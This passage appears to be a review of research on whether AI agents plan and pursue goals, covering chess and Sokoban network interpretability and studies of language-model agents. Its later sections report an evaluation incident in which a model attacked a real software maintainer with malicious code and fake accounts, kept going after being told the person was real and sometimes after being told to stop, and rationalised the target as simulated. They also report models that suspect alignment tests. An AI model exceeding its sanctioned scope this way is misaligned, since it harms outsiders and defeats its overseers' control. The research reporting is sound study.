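Even a good agent's small weaknesses compound over long tasks. Suppose an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible one to complete each stage of a task. Over 100 stages, its relative chance of success falls to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and over 500 stages to less than 1%. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses based only on its current state and doesn't randomise, its failure rate reaches any fixed limit below 100% at some goal depth. Such an agent cannot keep meeting the original theorem's standard as goals get longer, so a guarantee for the whole world becomes unrealistic.

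Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, meaning one possible result of one action in one state. If the agent's choices on goals about that transition pass a check, the error in its probability is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

At P = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit is about 0.005 for a perfect agent and 0.04 for one with a failure rate of 0.1. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it suits audits in a simulator better than exploration of an unknown world.

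In one experiment, Lu and colleagues used an agent that had learned parts of a 625-square maze. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent was designed to plan its routes on a learned map, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, so the result supports the check but does not show that a successful agent has to plan.

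An agent's behaviour reveals much less when the agent does badly. A robot that never goes through a certain doorway may have the wrong map, or it may have the right map and plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that an observer can always invent a false world in which the agent's poor performance would count as good. This resembles Shah's objection, except that the observer makes the behaviour look rational by choosing a convenient world rather than a convenient goal.

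### From a model to a search or a goal

The recent theorems establish that a capable agent's policy or stored values encode information about the world, but not that the agent searches. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's policy, so it recovers the same world model from a planner and a lookup table that have the same policy. Any conclusion that depends on the policy alone must be true of both, so it cannot show that the planner's mechanism is necessary.

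In the slippery square example, a table could list the right button for every value of k, and an observer could recover the 70% probability from it. The robot could instead store the number 7 and press green whenever k is at least 7. It would then be using a fact about the world without predicting or comparing the results of the two buttons. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for something specific such as planning.

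A table covering every goal in a large world would be impossibly big, so a real agent would have to store its knowledge more compactly. It might then keep a model to consult while acting, and might search with it. This is plausible, but the support comes from the arguments about compact policies, not from the recovery of a model. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it works this way. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban and reported signs of search.

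The theorems prove even less about whether the agent has goals of its own. In the work of Richens and colleagues, the agent receives each goal from outside, and its success is then measured. It must be as willing to succeed at most seven times as more than seven times, depending on the request. Assuming that an agent pursues whatever goal it receives cannot show what, if anything, it would pursue without being given one. The coherence theorems do not show this either, because they assume that the agent has preferences.

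An accurate world model makes dangerous plans easier to find. Richens and colleagues note that such a model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the world. A general agent with no harmful goal may therefore still encode the knowledge needed for a harmful plan, and a person who extracted its model could supply a harmful goal and search for a plan to achieve it.

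## Do game-playing networks play well without search, and do they plan inside?

Games are a good setting for studying how an agent chooses its actions because many game-playing programs combine a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. Researchers can switch off that search, measure how well the network plays alone, and then look inside the network for any search it learned in training.

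### Chess with the search switched off

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Its policy network suggests promising moves, and its value network estimates how the game will end from a given position. A programmed procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both networks to explore lines of play from the current position. It mostly examines moves that the policy network rates highly or that lead to positions with high estimates, then plays the move it has examined most. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, works the same way.

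Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) ran a tournament that included programs with and without search, and also tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player.

| Player | Programmed search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
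| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

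Without search, AlphaZero's policy network was 693 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, a gap at which it would be expected to score about 2% in games between them. Leela's policy network was 566 points weaker than Leela with search, but much stronger than AlphaZero's policy network. Leela's value network without search was 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with search. A better network can therefore make up for a lot of missing search, although search still helped every network in the tournament that could use it.

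### Imitating an engine that searches

Ruoss and colleagues trained the transformer in the table. They had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and the program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

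This player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain its strength, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Its Lichess rating against other programs was lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may be better at exploiting the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes. In the tournament, it remained 412 points below Stockfish, the program it learned from.

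Some of the transformer's failures occurred because its input was only the current position. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer had no record of earlier positions and could not anticipate such a draw. It could also fail to finish winning games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves looked no better than a mate in five. The transformer might begin one winning sequence, switch to another on its next turn, and eventually make a mistake. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the transformer gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The rated player therefore relied on an engine that searches in some winning positions.

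The player described as working "without search" also searches one move deep, since it lists every legal move, scores each by its predicted chance of winning and takes the best. Like the robot with stored values in the grid, it relies on consequences worked out beforehand, here by Stockfish. A program that uses only a value network also has to compare the positions its moves would lead to. A policy network is a cleaner test of play without search because it rates all the moves in a single pass.

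### How strong are search-free networks now?

Later work narrowed the gap. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reported that a transformer of the same kind matched AlphaZero at 400 simulations on puzzles when its training method gave partial credit for near misses. Ruoss and colleagues used this method for the version in the table. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, adapted the transformer's design to chess. Its networks played better than similarly sized ones from Ruoss and colleagues and used less computation. One of its networks recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only drawing move.

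*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes Leela's more recent BT4 network as playing at grandmaster level with its policy network alone. The network won all five test games against a person rated above 2100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, since grandmasters are much stronger than that opponent, but the description fits the earlier results. The strongest engines still use search. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks first, combines a small neural network with a conventional search, and Leela's developers normally run its networks with tree search too. A network can therefore play chess about as well as the best people without any programmed search, but not as well as the best programs.

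### Looking for future moves inside Leela

A network could play this well by applying rules of thumb to the current position, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight, or by looking ahead to what will happen after each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters looks ahead. The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where it stores information about a move.

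The study started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker network could not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The study counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

One experiment tested whether Leela's choice of first move depended on information about the third. The researchers made a small change to each puzzle that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activity for one square from the altered version into the original. Copying the activity in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's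 square and the altered square, the most influential had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries this information back to the first move. Attention heads pass information between positions in a transformer, and each head in Leela has 4,096 connections between squares. Removing only this head's connection from the third move's square to the first move's square had a larger effect than removing its other 4,095 connections together. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

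They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters. The probe shows that the information is present, and the other two experiments show that Leela uses it.

These results establish look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which a search would have to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looked varied greatly with the position.

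The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues selected positions that were hard to judge without looking ahead, and do not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles. Leela's training was also unusually favourable to look-ahead, because its policy network learned to predict the moves a tree search had preferred.

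### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela can find the right move internally and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activity after each layer of the same network through the steps that normally produce the final choice, to get the move Leela would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 after the last.

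In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb than one calculation gradually becoming more accurate.

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked. The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, but Leela replaced them with quiet moves in 68.3% of cases. Its last layers tended to favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions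 and lost 129.

One possible explanation was that training had taught Leela to prefer the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by analysing the positions with the tree search that supplies Leela's training examples. The search put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to prefer it. The positions probably never came up in training, and a habit of playing safe that works in ordinary games carried over to them.

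Leela also estimates the value of positions, and in 97.0% of the lost puzzles it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. A program that compared these two estimates would have preferred the correct move. The policy network does not have them when it chooses, because each new position requires a separate pass. Even so, the result shows that Leela does not reliably choose the move with the best predicted consequences. Look-ahead influences its choice, but learned habits can outweigh it.

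Other networks may rely more heavily on habits. Sandmann and colleagues cite research that found neural networks can do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, even though arithmetic has a simple exact procedure. A network can therefore have an ability that seems to require a general procedure without using one, so researchers have to check each case.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is hard to solve reliably without search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure and, unlike the chess networks, no searching program to imitate. Its three layers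 ran three times before each action, and its internal activity carried over from one action to the next.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the test levels. A large conventional network solved 96%, and an earlier design with a built-in way of simulating the future solved 84%. The training levels all had four boxes, but when Guez and colleagues added up to three more boxes, performance fell by only 3.5%. The network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it wait a few steps before acting.

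Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time, and the network did all three. But complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked for internal plans.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and four colleagues, used probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were too small to solve the puzzle themselves, and similar probes given only the board did much worse. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

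Researchers also saw the routes change. In one level, the network began with an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one after detecting that it was blocked. In another, it switched a box to a different target. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at the same time.

To test whether these routes guided the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then changed the activity in the third layer, adding a pattern that meant "never" to the squares of the short route and one that meant the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The player took the long route instead and solved the level in 98.8% of trials. In similar levels where the choice was how to push a box, the success rate was 80.6%.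 Adding random patterns of about the same strength worked in only 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

### Why waiting helps

Extra steps help because the network builds its routes gradually. When Bush and colleagues had it wait for five steps, it made 15 more passes through its layers, and the routes they decoded came steadily closer to what the player eventually did. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as these routes began to form.

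Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that without the extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels where placing it could block the others. Waiting for six steps prevented this, but the benefit of waiting shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

The network also gains time to compute by sometimes walking the player in a circle before an irreversible push, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Once the plan had formed, a probe could read the directions of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

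A later study from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure to the network's parameters. The network stores its routes in what the study calls path channels. Each channel is a grid the size of the board, and most represent movement in one direction. High activity on a square in the "right" channel for boxes means that a box there will go right. The network builds a plan in four steps:

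1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and the player, and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It repeatedly extends these fragments in both directions, with a preference for continuing straight on.
3. Where a fragment runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where fragments conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the others.

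The parameters that extend the routes encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a world model. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

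Whether this counts as search depends partly on the standard. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several complete plans, each with a value attached, and did not find them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in that sense. But it generates alternative partial routes, discards those that fail and acts on one that connects a box to a target. That is close to the definition of internal goal-directed optimisation, even if no single number in the network records how good a route is.

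### The October 2026 checklist

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) turned the findings of Bush and colleagues into an 11-item checklist to test whether AI agents could rediscover them. Four items describe how the network plans. It refines its plan over repeated passes, revises routes that are blocked or inferior, extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and can extend several partial plans in parallel.

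The agents worked in a simulated research community called Station. They received the trained network and were asked whether it planned, but they had no access to the original results or the internet. On average they recovered 75.8% of the checklist. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends, and they were better at reading information from the network than at changing its behaviour.

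The agents' work adds some support for the findings they recovered, though the checklist contains no new facts about the network. This support is not fully independent, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers and the language models behind the agents may have been trained on the 2025 paper.

### Larger boards

A general search procedure should still work on larger puzzles. The Sokoban network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and the part that turns its plan into an action accepts only that size. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part with probes, the rest of the network solved a 13-by-17 level, so the learned procedure was more general than the complete network.

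The network solved a 40-by-40 level only after *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* made the route-extending parameters 1.4 times as strong, which kept longer routes stable. Training had tuned the network's learned procedure for small boards, although the procedure could work on large ones.

### Did these networks do without search, or learn it?

Strong play without programmed search is not good evidence that a system can play well without planning internally. In Sokoban, a network trained without programmed search learned to plan. In chess, Leela's policy network sometimes looks ahead without a built-in search. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is similar to Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead.

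One result from Ruoss and colleagues fits this possibility. Among small transformers with the same number of parameters, those with two or four layers solved roughly half of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. More layers would help with look-ahead, which needs several steps in sequence, but they would also help with rules of thumb that build on one another. Someone would have to examine the transformer itself to find out which it uses.

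The evidence does not show that strong play requires internal planning either. Look-ahead in one network shows that training can produce it, but other networks might play equally well without it. Leela also seems to combine look-ahead with many rules of thumb, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to its strength in ordinary games. The look-ahead of a few moves found on difficult puzzles could matter a great deal in sharp positions and very little in quiet ones.

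Programmed search also remains useful to networks that can plan. Guez and colleagues' best network for difficult levels solved 80% of the hardest set in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took ten hours. Learned planning can therefore be a fast but less reliable approximation of search, like the chess transformer's imitation of Stockfish.

These networks have narrow goals. The Sokoban network receives the target positions as input and plans towards them, but its aim of putting boxes on them comes from training, and it has no input through which a user could ask for something else. Its plan can last from one action to the next, but only until the level ends. The version of Leela's policy network that Jenner and colleagues studied takes one position as input, outputs its move preferences and retains nothing for the next move, so it has to work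 out any plan again from the board. Both networks can look ahead within a game, but neither gives evidence of a goal that continues after the game ends.

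## Do language models pursue goals when they complete long tasks?

Language models now work as agents that read files, run programs and send messages for long stretches without help. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in simulated hacking challenges for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Runs that used the full allowance had a median length of 146 to 196 turns of reasoning and acting, depending on the model.

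Unlike the chess and Sokoban networks, these agents are trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning. In reasoning models, reinforcement learning also teaches them to write long chains of thought before answering, which lets them carry out more steps in sequence than their layers alone allow. A search could therefore take place in the text, inside the network as it produces each token, or both.

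Search is easiest to see in the text a model writes. In one of AISI's simulated challenges, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrote that it could not use email because the network blocked it, and that it could not open an account because of a test meant to keep out bots. It concluded that attacking through a contribution to outside software would not work unless a new release happened to appear. Listing routes and rejecting those that fail is search in the ordinary sense. But the text may omit or misdescribe part of what determines the model's choice. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and warn that it is unclear how to verify it. Researchers have therefore also looked for plans inside the model's neural network.

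### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that its internal activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, represented both "rabbit" and another rhyme, "habit". This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes before starting the line, rather than improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

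The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they added activity for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending. The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and was writing towards it. It wrote no reasoning beforehand, so this planning happened inside the network.

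The model planned one line of verse to fit a rhyme that the prompt called for, so this is planning within a task. It is less clear whether this is also search. The model had two candidate endings available, but the experiment does not show that it compared the lines each would lead to.

### A map and a route in a small model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model was given a text grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. The model therefore adjusts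 its route when the goal moves, at least when the prompt shows the goal's current position.

The researchers trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from the model's activity just before the model began to reason. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares, and about 75% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activity, was right about less than 40% of squares on those grids. On average, the better probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it was less accurate about walls.

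The model's moves were optimal on this blurred map 82.5% of the time. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of the model's errors may therefore have been sensible moves based on a faulty picture of the grid. However, its moves were optimal in the real grid more often than on the decoded map, so the model must have been using information that the probe missed.

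A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But shortest routes often continue in one direction for several squares, so a probe that had learned only that the goal lay to the east could easily beat chance by predicting "east" five times. The evidence for a ten-step internal plan is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that the model has partly settled its next move before writing anything.

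Reasoning reduced the probes' accuracy on the map from 75% to 60%. It also made the next move easier to read, but sequences of five or more moves harder. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from its surroundings towards its next action. A simpler explanation for the next-move result may be that the model had already written down its decision and the probe picked this up.

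The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by copying in activity from a grid in which the model or the goal stood somewhere else. Changing one layer at a time, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the result does not isolate a plan. The couplets and the Sokoban network provide better evidence, because researchers there changed a particular plan and the behaviour changed accordingly.

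### How hard does a model try?

A model that plans may still put little effort into the goal it receives. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt. Failing at a task may only mean that the task is too hard, so they first tested each ability separately and then calculated how well the model would do if it used all of them. Their score is

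(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5/2 = 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over the random average when it could have gained 2 cm. A model that measures less accurately but builds towers as tall as its measurements allow scores 1, even if its towers are shorter.

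In this task, a single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging 25 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 cm. Models took many measurements when estimating one block's height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when the estimate was the first step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

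Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None was clearly making full use of its abilities on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Both did very well on a task that required planning and then building two towers of similar height, even though one action in five failed at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a general property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

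This evidence shows that the models pursued goals they were given, to varying degrees. It does not show how they did so, because a model with a trained habit of measuring carefully would score as high as one that calculated whether another measurement was worth the effort. A low score also does not mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which would discourage them from taking many measurements. They also excluded reasoning models, because these tended to invent the results of their own actions. Current agents are reasoning models, and AISI's experience suggests that some of them have the opposite fault.

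### Do errors become more random as tasks get longer?

If a model pursued the wrong goal consistently, its failures should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. With squared errors, the total is bias² + variance. The share due to variance, which the paper calls error-incoherence, runs from 0 for a model that always fails in the same way to 1 for a model whose failures are entirely inconsistent.

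Suppose two coding agents each write a program that has to pass ten tests, and both fail two tests on average. The first agent fails the same two every time. Its error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each test in a random fifth of its runs. Its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total is again 0.2, but the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. Another run might therefore fix the second agent's program but not the first's.

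Hägele and colleagues measured the random share of errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. This share grew the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts still had a larger random share of errors, although they were about as accurate.

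Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained transformers to imitate a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (random error), which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps.

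Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. They argue that very few of the ways a complicated system can behave amount to optimising one fixed thing, so developers would need considerable effort to make a model behave that way. Rarity alone is a poor reason for this, since networks that can multiply are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and training can produce them. Their better reason is that small random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and in the real world an agent often cannot undo what it has done.

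However, averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, though it left the bias unchanged. Letting models reason more also made most of them slightly more consistent. An agent that checks its work could therefore last longer on a task than the trend suggests.

These results concern supplied goals, since every task had a correct answer and bias was measured against it. They show that a model often fails to reach such a goal in unpredictable ways, which is different from having no goal. A person who attempts a hard crossword several times will make different mistakes each time while still wanting to solve it. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks rewarded what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

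### An agent that kept going

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In the worst run, the model tried to get in through an unrelated outside software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

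AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, the institute thought this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Instead of giving up, Mythos 5 kept looking for ways around each obstacle, as Soares would expect of a system that wants something in the behaviourist sense. The goal came from the exercise, but nobody had approved the methods Mythos 5 used.

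Järviniemi and colleagues investigated what would have made the model stop. Long-running agents periodically replace their transcript with a summary so that they don't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Yet it carried on in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in three runs out of 25.

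This only superficially resembles the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, because the rat experiments made the outcome less attractive, whereas these edits made only the means look worse. An agent that cared only about the flag would have carried on too. A closer equivalent to the rat experiments would be to tell the model that nobody needs the flag any more and see whether it still attacks. The response to the direct prohibition does rule out a fixed routine that runs to the end whatever the model reads.

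The model's explanations suggest a different kind of habit. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that AISI had invented the person. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from Anthropic made fewer of these errors, so poor reasoning ability does not explain them.

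Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to complete the assigned task. Training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish, whether or not the evidence supported it. They describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, something other than the written reasoning had already biased the model's decision about whether the attack was acceptable, and the reasoning only supplied a justification.

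Persistence can come from a goal and a habit together. Mythos 5 seems to have planned its route to the flag, which is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Its tendency to keep going even when this harms other people may be a habit that training reinforced over thousands of tasks, rather than a decision it makes each time. Similarly, a person might carefully plan how to finish a report and stay late every night out of habit.

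The tendency carried over to other tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges, each with its own target, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs and the other models in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. When Mythos 5 did not attempt an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Anthropic's later models attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the tests cannot show how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

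A model willing to finish any assignment by any means would keep that willingness from one user to the next, and could act against everyone else's wishes. But the willingness would not give the model an outcome of its own to pursue. Each exercise supplied a new flag, and neither the incident nor the simulations showed Mythos 5 working towards the same result in unrelated tasks. Its behaviour is best classed as pursuit of a supplied goal, which was dangerous because the model was consistently willing to use any means.

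The incident also limits how far one can generalise from the random errors that Hägele and colleagues found. Mythos 5 behaved differently across the original 43 runs, but once it had settled on the attack, it made the same bad choice in run after run of the replication. An agent's choice of plan on a long task can apparently depend heavily on chance, even when the agent then sticks to that plan very consistently.

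### Would any preference outlast the task?

A model with a lasting goal should tend to seek the same thing in many tasks, whatever the user has asked for. GPT-OSS-20B showed a small tendency of this kind towards keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were steps towards it. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

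A learned association is a more likely explanation for the model's attraction to keys than a lasting goal. Keys usually mean progress in games, and the researchers suggest that the model had absorbed this association from its training data and did not always suppress it. The association could draw the model towards a key without any plan to own one. A goal would be plausible only if the model went to some trouble to get keys in settings that do not resemble a game.

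In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for lasting preferences more directly. They described pairs of outcomes to language models, asked which one each model preferred, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer cycles like the fruit trader's. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow, and that developers would not want some of these values.

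Others have found such answers unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural values models express varied a great deal with the format of the question. The two findings could both be true, since a model's average answers over many questions in one format could form an orderly ranking while another format produces a different one. But a ranking that depends on the format is a poor candidate for a goal that the model carries from one task to another.

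Even with a stable ranking, a model's choices could fit a utility function without the model consulting one, a limitation that also applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The choices in *Utility Engineering* were also mostly answers to questions, and AISI's replications give a reason to doubt that answers predict actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

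## Do systems built without outcome-based training keep their ability?

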